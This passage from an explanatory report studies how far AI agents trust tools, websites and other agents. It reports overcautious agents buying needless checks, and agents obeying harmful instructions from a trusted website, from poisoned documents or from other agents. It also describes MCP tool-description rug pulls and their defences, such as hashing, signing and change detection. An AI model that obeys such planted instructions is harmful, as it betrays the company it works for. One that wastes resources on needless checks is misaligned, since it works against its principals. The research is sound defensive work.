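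The 2.5 per cent is the probability that the source is an attacker. It equals the probability of harm only when the payment is large enough for the attacker to strike. A patient attacker will leave a 50-dollar payment alone, so the risk of theft rises with the amount. How far an agent may rely on a source should therefore depend on the stakes of the action as well as on the record. A record can justify fewer checks for honest mistakes, but in the example it never justifies raising the limit that guards against theft, whether it contains 50 results or 5,000.

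The bookkeeping agent's company already has such a limit, because it exempts invoices below 10,000 dollars from a second signature. At a risk of 2.5 per cent, that limit makes sense only if a second signature costs at least 250 dollars. If a second signature costs 4 dollars, the limit makes sense only if no more than one source in 2,500 would steal a payment of that size. An attacker who knows the policy can also avoid the second signature by sending an invoice for 9,900 dollars.

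Chu and Huang apply the same kind of rule to longer tasks, where a check can also inform later decisions. A reliable partner may still be worth checking if an error would cause a large loss, and checking an unreliable one is useless if no result could change what the agent does next. In one of their scenarios, a test carries a penalty of 0.30 units and reduces the expected loss by only 0.046, so the agent should skip it, but six of the seven models they evaluated chose to test.

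The simple rule assumes that a check always reveals the harm, but real checks miss some of it. The telephone call in the earlier example catches eight wrong account numbers in ten, which raises the multiple from 40 to 50. A check that catches only half would raise it to 80. Asking the accounting server to confirm its own answer would catch almost no thefts, since whoever controls the server also controls the confirmation. Attackers can also choose a kind of harm that the usual check misses, so a check's success rate on honest mistakes will probably overstate how well it catches attacks. For example, reading every reply from postmark-mcp would not have revealed the blind copy.

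## Whether AI agents trust established sources too much

A clean record is a good reason for agents to check a source less often for honest mistakes, but they should still check large payments. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether AI agents behave this way, and have found both too little trust and too much. In some experiments, agents waste money checking partners they could safely rely on. In others, five pieces of good advice from a website make an agent far more likely to carry out a harmful request.

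### A price on checking

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses a game to count the checks an agent skips. Four agents try to escape a room by entering a password made of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the other three, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can do nothing, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password that may include answers it has never seen. A correct password frees all surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. The agents that escape score the coins they have left.

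Three of the agents used the model that Chen was testing. The fourth, called D, followed a script, so Chen could choose the games in which it was wrong. Some models check a lot regardless of who their teammates are, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If a model checks less than its version without memory, the difference measures the trust it has formed.

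The table gives the average number of checks per game by the three agents together.

| Model | Teammates are strangers | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

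When D was always right, the first four models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checks less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut them at all. One mistake by D in the first game stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from forming any trust in D, but Sonnet 4.6 ended up checking no more than it did when D was always right.

These cuts are not necessarily over-trust. In the runs where D was always right, every coin spent on checking it was wasted, and Chen didn't calculate how many checks would have been best for an agent that couldn't know this in advance. But the cuts do leave an agent exposed. Multiplying Opus 4.6's total checks by the share that went to D gives about 1.2 checks of D per game when D was a stranger and 0.16, or one every six games, when D was a partner with a clean record. If D had turned hostile then, its first wrong answer would probably have gone unchecked.

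### When a reliable partner fails

In another set of runs, D was right for three games, wrong in the fourth and fifth, and right again in the last six. Opus 4.6 averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed and 4.86 for strangers. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20 and 5.30. Both models lost only part of their trust in the team.

The averages leave out the two games in which D was wrong but include the three before it failed, so the models probably checked more after the failures than these averages show. But they can't have gone back to checking the whole team as much as they would strangers. Even if Opus had made no checks in the first three games, it would have averaged only 3.8 checks over the last six, and Sonnet 4.3.

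Much of the remaining trust was in the other teammates, which had done nothing wrong. By the same rough multiplication, Sonnet checked D about 1.1 times per game in these runs, close to its 1.25 for a stranger. Opus checked D about 0.7 times, compared with 1.2 for a stranger. That seems sensible, especially since the agents weren't told about D's mistakes and had to infer them from two conflicting answers to D's puzzle, or from the death of a teammate that had volunteered a wrong password.

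The models differed in whom they checked after D failed once early on. GPT-5.1 raised D's share of its checks from 7 to 48 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it from 3 to 28 per cent. Opus and Sonnet kept D's share at about a quarter. Opus checked everyone more than it would have if D had a perfect record, but Sonnet did not.

But when D was wrong in the first two games, Opus and Sonnet aimed more than half of their checks at it. When it was wrong in the first and fifth games instead, its share was only 37 per cent for Opus and 24 per cent for Sonnet. A hostile source would therefore draw less of such an agent's scrutiny by spacing out its attacks. Chen concludes that clustered failures sustain suspicion for longer. The results support this for the share of checks aimed at D, but not for the total number of checks. Opus made 2.23 checks per game after clustered failures and 2.27 after scattered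 ones.

The effect of a good start also differed between models. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 per cent of its checks at D when the two failures had followed three good games, and 55 per cent when the failures had come first. The good games seem to have made it more lenient. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were instead harder on a partner that failed after a good start. Chen ran each of these conditions only ten times per model, so the differences between models are suggestive at best.

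D was faulty rather than hostile. It failed on a fixed schedule, the stakes were the same in every game, and it went back to giving correct answers. A hostile source would pick the most valuable game and might need to cheat only once. An agent's main protection against a source that turns hostile is therefore the checking it still does just before the first failure. Its response afterwards matters only if the source gets another chance to do harm.

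### The cost of never trusting

Gemini 2.5 Flash never learned to rely on its teammates and had the lowest score in every condition. In the runs where D sometimes failed, 44 per cent of its agents survived, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Its agents kept checking until the game killed them, and 99 per cent of their deaths came in rounds where nobody volunteered a password.

Trust harmed GPT-5.1 in a different way, because about a third of its deaths followed a wrong password. The survival rates imply that wrong passwords killed about 5 per cent of its agents per game, compared with about 0.6 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Trust still led to better results because the rules penalize delay heavily and treat every death as equally bad. Chen's ranking of the models might not hold for the bookkeeping agent, because paying an invoice a day late usually costs a company very little, while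 paying a thief may cost it the whole payment.

### Checks that weren't worth buying

Chu and Huang can identify mistaken choices because each of their 324 scenarios states how likely the partners are to fail and what every action costs. A program checks every possible sequence of three decisions to find the one with the lowest expected cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios, or 96.9 per cent. The other six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 per cent of scenarios.

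Many of the models' mistakes were overly cautious. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to skip an optional test of a partner, but the six weaker models bought the test in 108 of 192 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 bought it in 29 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

Some models also skipped tests that were worth the money. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in eight of 42 scenarios and Qwen3.8 27B in five. Others failed to notice that ordinary work can test a partner without a separate test. For example, an agent can follow one adviser's route and learn whether that adviser is any good, or reserve two advisers' routes and learn only that at least one worked. Reserving two routes is slightly cheaper at first, but following one leads to better decisions later. In 15 scenarios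 with this trade-off, Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving 14 times. For seven of them, Chu and Huang had a matching version that offered the same information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet 5 bought the audit every time.

Sonnet 5 responds to labeled checks but misses evidence that comes up during its work, which is where a source that has turned hostile is most likely to leave traces. A company that judged the model by how often it pays for checks would wrongly think it very careful.

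Telling the models exactly how likely each partner was to be reliable did not solve the problem. On a smaller set of scenarios, Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes with this information but made five new ones. Its mistakes seem to come partly from how it uses probabilities, not just from how it estimates them.

These results are good evidence against the idea that agents simply trust too much. But the scenarios are easier than real use, because the agent knows from the rules what kinds of failure to expect and none of its partners is trying to harm it. In practice, an agent has to estimate the probability of an attack from a record that a patient attacker can fake.

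### Five good steps and a harmful sixth

*The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a source that earns trust in order to abuse it. The researchers built 56 simulated company systems, which combine eight kinds of office work with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data, deleting records or changing where a payment goes. A coding agent received an ordinary task, searched a closed test network for help, and found a website that the researchers controlled. The site gave five steps of correct advice, each of which the agent could confirm immediately. Its last page then presented a harmful action as a required part of the task. The agent could always finish the task safely without that action.

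The attack worked in an average of 71.4 per cent of the 56 environments. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, carried out the harmful action in 48 of them, ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash in 38, and QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus in 34. The researchers measured success by changes in the company's systems, not by what the agent reported, so the agents did carry out these actions. They allowed up to two attempts in each environment and counted the attack as successful if either worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Four existing attack methods, tested without the helpful steps, averaged between 19.6 and 32.1 per cent.

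The last page also used several kinds of persuasion: official-looking branding, official-sounding policy, a shortcut, a deadline and a warning about what the agent would lose by refusing. The high success rate could come from the earlier help, the persuasion, or both. Xu and colleagues varied the number of helpful steps for two of the agents and, in separate tests, removed parts of the persuasion.

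| What the website did | GPT-5.5 in Codex | GLM-5.3-Flash in ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| Full persuasion, no earlier help | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Five helpful steps, persuasion without the policy claims | 12.5% | 41.0% |
| Five helpful steps and full persuasion | 85.7% | 67.9% |

After five good steps, Codex still refused in seven of eight environments if the page cited no policy, even though the page kept the deadline, shortcut, warning and branding. Without the earlier help, the full page succeeded in only a quarter of environments. When the full page followed the earlier help, the success rate was far higher than the sum of the separate success rates, so earned trust and wording each seem to have made the other more effective.

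ZCode's results are less clear. The rates for help alone and policy claims alone add up to more than the rate for both together, so the two effects may simply have added to each other. Settling this would require the missing fourth condition, with neither help nor policy claims.

It's also unclear whether the five helpful steps made the agent trust the website in particular. By the sixth page, the agent had spent most of the session following instructions and seeing them work, which might make it more likely to follow the next instruction from anyone. The researchers could have tested this by having one site give the help and an unrelated site make the request, but they didn't. When they added the helpful steps to two of the older attacks, their success rate roughly doubled on ZCode, to between 52 and 55 per cent, but reached only 32 per cent on Codex.

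In the "long con", the site earned the agent's trust within a single task, so the result doesn't show whether a year of good service would have a proportionally larger effect. The attacker also needed to know a lot about the task in advance, including how the company does the work and what the agent would search for. The paper's breakdown by type of harm contradicts itself. It reports that all three agents fell for every attack of one type, then that two of them tended to resist that type. The overall totals don't have this problem.

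Getting an agent to read such a site seems easy. The researchers put harmless versions of their help pages on the public web and let ZCode search with Bing. ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 tasks and followed its guidance in 43. Newer models may not be safer. The full attack succeeded against the older GLM-5.1 in 25.0 per cent of environments, compared with 67.9 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers attribute this to the older model's tendency to check more and the newer one's stronger focus on completing tasks.

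### A website can't grant permission

The researchers' defence, which they call action-authorization separation, leaves the agent free to learn from a website but doesn't let the website authorise anything. Before any action on a list of sensitive operations, the agent must confirm that:

- the action comes from the user or a system rule, or the user has explicitly endorsed it;
- no safe way of completing the task avoids it;
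- the company's permission table allows whoever requested it to do so.

If any of these checks fails, the agent refuses and looks for a safe alternative. The agent doesn't consider the site's record, so past helpfulness doesn't exempt a site from the checks.

With these rules in the agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, the attack never succeeded on Codex or ZCode, and both agents finished every task. With prompt versions of four other defences, the attack succeeded between 0 and 21.4 per cent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to two of them, CaMeL and StruQ, because the originals change the model's training or the system around it, which a prompt can only imitate.

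The perfect score probably overstates how well the defence would work elsewhere. Xu and colleagues tested it on the same 56 environments as the attack, and their attacker did not try to get around it. Every environment also had a safe alternative by design, so the harmful action always failed the second test. In real work, a user may want the quicker of two acceptable methods, and a model that applied that test strictly would refuse it. The rules are also only text in a prompt, and the model has to apply them correctly every time.

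Like other checks of authority, the defence would miss a false account number on Harrow Paper's invoice. The payment would pass all three tests because the user asked for it, paying the invoice requires a transfer, and the company allows the agent to make transfers.

### Orders from another agent

Agents also take instructions from each other, sometimes even when the other agent has no track record. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would install malicious software on the computer they were running on. Seventeen did so when a user's prompt told them to, 15 when the instruction was hidden in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when the command came from another agent.

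In the third test, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the computer's command line. Three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, ran the command when another agent sent it, though they had refused it when they read it in a document. The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the software once in up to 18 attempts, so the totals don't show how often it obeyed. The contrast between commands from documents and commands from other agents is based on only three models. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first one's instructions and return the results, so it may have obeyed because of its role and not because it trusted another AI. It also never saw the document, so it missed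 the clearest sign that something was wrong, which was that the order had been hidden in a file.

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) found that building trust between two agents made one easier for the other to persuade with the same arguments. Both agents in a pair ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers had them build rapport in a few friendly messages, or gave one of them a scripted history or a system prompt that described a trusting relationship. Friendliness is not evidence of competence or honesty, so this is a clearer case of misplaced trust than Chen's, where the agents had a record to judge by. Buyl and colleagues also found that models do not necessarily trust other models more than they trust users.

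The agents also answered a standard psychological questionnaire about trust. Their answers had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with how easily they gave way. An operator therefore can't find out how much an agent trusts a source by asking the agent. All three models are now old, but the finding is a good reason to count checks, as Chen did.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how trust between agents affects how much sensitive information they reveal. One agent held information such as salaries or an access code, and another asked for help with a task that required only part of it. With GPT as the model, the first agent revealed more than necessary in 5 per cent of conversations at the lowest trust setting and 41 per cent at the highest. With the small Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 5 to 71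 per cent. The agents also completed more of their tasks at higher trust settings.

However, the researchers set the trust level themselves instead of having it earned, and a higher level also loosened the rules on what the agent could disclose and encouraged it to give more detail. Some of the increase is therefore built into the experiment. It is still a fair warning to developers who give their agents trust scores, because if a high score relaxes the rules on disclosure, a colleague that turns hostile will get more information than it needs.

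### Tools that are wrong

Most of an agent's sources give it facts rather than orders. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tests what happens when one of those facts is false. The researchers started from runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. They replaced one essential tool result with a bad one and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They did this in 3,175 runs with three models, and the agent still reached the right answer in 87.5 per cent of the runs they judged. GPT-4.1 recovered 94 to 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 71 to 78 per cent.

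That is better than the other evidence would suggest, but in 54.8 per cent of the judged runs the agent got the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agents often noticed missing or irrelevant results but usually missed false ones that were fluently written. This omission matters to a company almost as much as the answer, because if the agent works around a bad result without reporting it, nobody learns that the source failed and the failure is not added to the source's record.

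The agents could recover because their other tools had not been compromised. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such tools. They asked five models, all from 2024, to judge whether claims were true, and planted false passages in the search results. When half of the passages were false, between 36 and 76 per cent of the agents' verdicts were wrong, compared with 5 to 15 per cent without the attack. When one passage in ten was false, an average of 40 per cent of verdicts were wrong. These figures exclude cases in which the agent declined to answer.

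Passages in a neutral news style misled the agents more often than formal passages full of citations (54.8 against 42.4 per cent). Official language greatly helped the website get an agent to do something harmful, but false facts seem to mislead agents more often without it. A wrong account number in an otherwise ordinary invoice is an example of a false fact in very neutral text.

An agent sometimes gives up a correct belief because a tool contradicts it. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision model on photographs that contained a certain object, along with a detection tool's report on whether the object was there. When the report was accurate, the model put the probability that it could see the object at 99.3 per cent. When the report falsely said the object was absent, the probability fell to 14.2 per cent. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the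 picture raised it only to 46.1 per cent.

The same researchers also tested real tool errors. When the model had been right beforehand and the tool was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9 per cent). This figure is rough because another model judged the tools' outputs, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35 per cent of the items. Even so, the effect was far smaller than the near-collapse in the detection experiment, where the false report directly contradicted what the model could see.

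Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, offer a formula for how much a model should defer to a tool. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. If *η* is the model's log-odds for the correct answer before it uses the tool, *ν* is the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, and *λ* is the weight the model gives the tool, from 0 to 1, then the revised log-odds are

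*η* + *λ*(*ν* − *η*).

Suppose the model is 99 per cent sure of the correct answer and the tool's evidence supports it at only 90 per cent. With *λ* at one half, the model ends up 96.8 per cent sure, which more than triples its chance of being wrong. If the model's own belief is at least as strong as the support it can expect from the tool, the best weight for the tool's evidence is zero. The formula treats the two as rival opinions, but if the tool offered independent evidence, a result that supported the answer at 90 per cent should make the model more confident.

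The data follow the predicted pattern. In tests with the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, using a tool turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.2 per cent of cases where the model's own belief was stronger than the tool's support, and in 0.5 per cent of the rest. Not every error came from the tool. In one case the tool's calculation was correct, but the model still dropped the right option for one that looked more direct.

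To test whether the word "tool" makes a difference, the researchers took misleading clues that had caused such errors and presented each one in several ways. Averaged over three models, the clue overturned a correct answer 49.8 per cent of the time as a tool's output, 44.1 per cent as plain context and 69.2 per cent in a framing they call "reflection". Adding a warning to the tool version cut the rate to 19.1 per cent. The rates would be much lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose cases that had gone wrong before. The small gap between tool output and plain context suggests that these models defer to almost any information they are given, not to tools in particular.

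In these last two studies, the model started with a correct belief. The bookkeeping agent, by contrast, doesn't know which account belongs to Harrow Paper, so a warning to trust its own judgement wouldn't help. It would need a second record to check against, such as the last ten payments.

### What developers ask of their models

A developer can try to train better judgement into the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly gives the model factors and priorities to weigh. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out sensible rules itself and to know when those rules don't apply.

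Relying on an agent's judgement about how far to trust a source is attractive because no short list of rules can cover how much to check in every situation. But Chu and Huang's results show that current models decide this unevenly, even when given all the numbers. An operator who relies on judgement also can't be sure that the agent will telephone the supplier before every payment above a certain size.

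Anthropic doesn't present training as a complete answer. In its announcement of the constitution, it concedes that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document. It warns elsewhere that attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a tool with too many permissions or a badly configured system around it. A payment limit enforced by separate software would hold even if the model's judgement failed.

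### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies combines a long record, a deliberate attack and a check with a price.

| Experiment | Did the source earn a record? | Was it hostile? | Did checking have a measured cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Yes, over several games | No, it failed on a schedule | Yes |
| Chu and Huang | Briefly, over three decisions | No | Yes |
| Xu, Dong and colleagues | Yes, over five steps in one task | Yes | No |
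| Lupinacci and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

The evidence that agents trust too much is strongest for requests that a helpful website presents as official, commands passed on by another agent, and fluent false statements that the agent can't easily check against anything else. Over-checking appears mostly in scenarios that offer an explicit test and have no hostile party. The same agent could easily make both mistakes, for example by paying for a useless audit of an honest colleague and later accepting a thief's account number.

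A better experiment would give an agent hundreds of correct results from one source over many sessions, then a single false fact with no instruction or persuasion attached. A second agent would get the same false fact from an unfamiliar source. Both agents could pay for an independent check, and the researchers would vary the size of the payment at stake. If the first agent checked less often than the second on small payments but just as often on large ones, it would be using the source's record properly. If it also skipped the check on large payments, it would be trusting the source too much, and an attacker could exploit this by supplying correct results until a large payment was at stake.

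## Checking that a tool or agent is still the one that was approved

In Chen's experiment, most models checked a partner less once it had proved reliable. An ordinary program doesn't do this, so a company can use one to compare every tool with the version a person approved. The comparison is exact and takes little compute, but for most tools it covers only a description.

### Comparing hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single word changes the whole hash, as the first 16 characters show for these two sentences:

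```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog   d7a8fbb307d78094...
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog   e4c4d8f3bf76b692...
```

An MCP client could use this to check tools as follows:

1. When the user approves a tool, the client writes out its name, description and input format in a fixed layout, computes the hash and stores it.
2. Whenever the server sends the definition again, the client recomputes the hash before the model reads the text.
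3. If the two hashes match, the client passes the definition to the model.
4. If they differ, the client holds the definition back, shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

The client has to compare hashes before the agent reads the tool descriptions. In Invariant Labs' attack, the agent only had to read the trivia tool's new description for the attack to work, so comparing hashes just before a tool call would have been too late. The fixed layout prevents false alarms when a server lists the same fields in a different order. The client also has to keep the old text, because the hashes don't show which words changed.

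The hash has to cover everything the model reads. A tool's input format contains a short description of each field, and *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that attackers can hide instructions there too. A client that hashed only the main description would miss them.

### Signatures and pinned versions

A client can check a digital signature the first time it uses a tool, when it has no stored hash to compare. The provider computes the signature from the tool's definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that text. If Postmark had published a public key for this purpose, users could have seen that postmark-mcp didn't come from Postmark.

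Version pinning means setting software to use one exact version of a package instead of the latest. Anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have kept the harmless program when 1.0.16 came out.

### The ETDI proposal

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that combines these methods. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change to the definition requires a new version number and a new signature. The client checks the signature and compares the definition with the one the user last approved.

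| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A tool it has never seen | Asks the user to approve it |
| The same version and the same hash | Uses the tool without asking |
| The same version but a different hash | Logs possible tampering and asks again |
| A newer version | Asks again |
| An older version | Logs a warning, then allows or blocks it according to policy |

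Two of these responses look too lenient. An honest provider never changes a definition without changing its version, so the client could refuse such a change instead of asking a user who may click "yes". In the paper's simplified code, a client with no rule against older versions stores the older one as approved without asking anybody. An attacker could use this to bring back a properly signed version with a known flaw.

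Bhatt and colleagues add two layers. In the first, an identity provider, which is a service that vouches for accounts, issues an OAuth token that identifies the tool, its version and its permissions. Clients can then rely on a few identity providers instead of keeping a key for every developer, and a provider can cancel a token if something goes wrong.

The second is a policy engine, a separate program that permits or denies each call based on the tool, the action, the target, and circumstances such as the time and the user's department. A policy could let the accounting tool read invoices but not payroll files, or stop one tool from calling another. Unlike the rest of ETDI, the policy engine limits what an approved tool can do even if the tool's definition never changes.

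The policy engine works only if every access goes through it, so Bhatt and colleagues want the software around it certified or audited. They published working code, but they argue for ETDI's security from its design and didn't measure how many attacks it stops or how users respond to its prompts.

### What the protocols require

MCP requires none of this. In April 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote that it did not require tool definitions to be signed or pinned to a version. The protocol's July changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists nine major and 12 minor changes, none of which adds a signature, a hash or a rule about renewed approval.

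The current Model Context Protocol rules recommend that a server offering notices of changes to its tool list send them to subscribed clients, but a hostile server can ignore this. The July revision also requires servers to attach a suggested lifetime to the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A client that follows the suggestion will fetch the definitions often and could compare them each time, but it isn't required to.

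If a server starts using a different authorization service, the revision requires the client to register again and forbids it from reusing its old credentials. The revision does not require the client to react when a tool's description changes.

A client also can't rely on what a server reports about itself. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python library warns that the name and version a server attaches to its results are "self-reported and unverified" and should never affect security. Postmark-mcp, for example, kept reporting an old version number.

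The official MCP server registry, a public catalogue still in preview, goes a little further. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name, but leaves scanning the code to others. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that every update needs a new version label and that publishers can't alter a published entry.

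How firmly an entry identifies the code depends on the package type. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires a SHA-256 hash for one format, MCPB. The registry doesn't verify the hash, but clients do before installation. For container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, a publisher may give a hash or an ordinary label. An npm entry gives a name and a version. A remote server's entry gives a web address, which doesn't identify any particular code.

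The Agent2Agent protocol has a detailed method for signing agent cards, the files in which agents describe themselves. The signature field was added in July 2025, and version 1.0 of the protocol specified how to use it (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The publisher puts the card into a standard layout and signs it, and the client rebuilds the same layout and checks the signature. This stops an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send tasks.

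However, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, agents don't have to sign their cards, though clients should verify any signature they find. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers must turn on signing and verification separately, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains.

The client also has to decide whose signatures to accept. A card can include the web address of the key for checking it, so an impostor could sign a false card and point to their own key. A valid signature also doesn't show that the card is the one the company approved, since the owner can sign a new one at any time. To detect such a change, the client still needs the hash of the approved card.

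### What clients do when a definition changes

ChatGPT seems to have the strictest procedure among the major clients. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, ChatGPT stores a reviewed snapshot of a published plugin's tools. A developer who changes a name, description or input format has to submit a new version for scanning and review. OpenAI's developer documentation instead mentions "continuous review" of tool updates for published plugins, so the procedure may have changed. Users who connect a server directly press a refresh button to load new definitions.

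Apps that a company approves for its own staff also use a "frozen" snapshot, according to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification*. An administrator has to refresh and republish the app after a change, but ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that it needs review. Until they act, users may get errors if the new tools don't fit the old definitions. These errors can happen because the snapshot fixes only the tool descriptions, while calls still go to the live server. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* makes the company responsible for checking that the server is safe.

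Code editors rely more on their users. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes VS Code as always asking the user before it runs a tool from an MCP server. But if a project's files include the settings for a server, trusting the project also means trusting the server. VS Code's documentation tells users to review those settings, including changes made by other people. Cursor, another editor, had a flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-54136) because it tied approval to a server's name. Someone who could edit the project could keep an approved server's name but change its command, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again.

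Companies can also do the comparison themselves. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft's guidance recommends routing calls through a central gateway and keeping a registry of pinned tool definitions, so that a changed definition raises an alert.

### Prompts that nobody reads

Most changes to a tool's description are legitimate. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a developer's routine update that rewords three descriptions and sets off three alarms. A hash can't distinguish such an update from an attack.

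Suppose, using invented figures, that a company uses 20 servers, each server changes its descriptions twice a month, and one update in 5,000 is hostile. Staff will see 480 prompts a year and meet a hostile update about once a decade. If reading each change properly costs 4 dollars of staff time, then even if the reader always spots a hostile update, the reading is worthwhile only when such an update could cost more than 20,000 dollars.

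The staff will therefore learn to trust the prompts, as agents learn to trust sources, and will probably click "approve" when the hostile update arrives. *Why MCP security is different* also says that few users look at what an update changed, though it gives no figures. Some users want to avoid the prompts altogether. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a developer complains that a harmless logging tool interrupts the agent every time it runs.

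trackr.live suggests sending a change to a review queue, instead of raising a security alarm, when the server's version number has changed too. This would cut the noise, but the server reports that number itself, so an attacker who raises it gets the gentler treatment. A safer way to reduce the prompts would be to sort changes by what the tool can do. The company could accept a reworded weather tool automatically and have a person read every change to a tool that can move money or ask for new permissions.

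### Old flaws and stolen keys

Pinning a version blocks security fixes as well as hostile updates. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects clients to remote servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer, and it affected hundreds of thousands of developers' systems. Anyone who had pinned a vulnerable version would have stayed exposed after the fix came out.

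As a middle course, a company can wait before it installs new versions. Koi exposed postmark-mcp eight days after the malicious release, so a two-week delay would have been enough to avoid it. Waiting only works if somebody else installs the update first and notices the problem. Urgent repairs also need an exception, which an attacker can exploit by calling a hostile update a security fix.

Signatures have a similar weakness. An attacker who steals a provider's private key can sign a hostile version, and the client will treat it as an ordinary update until somebody discovers the theft. A provider who was hostile from the start can sign a hostile version with their own key.

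### The same description with different code

Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull shows what hashing can miss. A user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper", which needs permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, the provider keeps the stated version at 1.0 but changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds.

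If the provider doesn't change the signed definition, the hash still matches and the user sees no prompt. ETDI addresses this by including a hash of the service's API contract, a file that describes which requests the service accepts and the format of its replies. But the provider can add the search without changing that file. The policy engine could block access to the documents if the tool has no other way to reach them.

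If a program runs on the user's computer, the client can hash the program as well as its description. This would have caught the line added to postmark-mcp to copy emails, but it also flags every legitimate update and doesn't cover code that the program downloads later. The client can't hash a remote server's program because it never receives it. The operator can replace the code between two calls without issuing a new version.

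Agent cards reveal even less about how an agent will behave. According to Ghumare, a card describes an agent's skills only by names, tags and examples. The owner of the purchasing agent could replace its language model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a different warehouse database, and the card would still be accurate.

A matching hash proves only that the hashed material has not changed. The accounting server could give a thief's account number after two years of correct answers while its name, description, input format and signature still match what the company approved.

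## Detecting a change in behaviour

A company can also watch the accounting server's answers for signs of a change. Statisticians use the term change detection for following a series of observations to find out when the process behind them has changed. Factories use it to notice when a machine starts making faulty parts.

A change detector can raise a false alarm, or it can detect a real change late, after the source has done more harm. Making the detector more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed language models as the same problem of keeping the delay short without raising too many false alarms.

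### A running score

The best-known method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence that a source has changed. After each result *x*, the new score is

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + ln(*P*₁(*x*) / *P*₀(*x*))).

Here *P*₀(*x*) is the probability that a healthy source produces the result *x*, and *P*₁(*x*) is the probability that a changed source produces it. The detector raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold.

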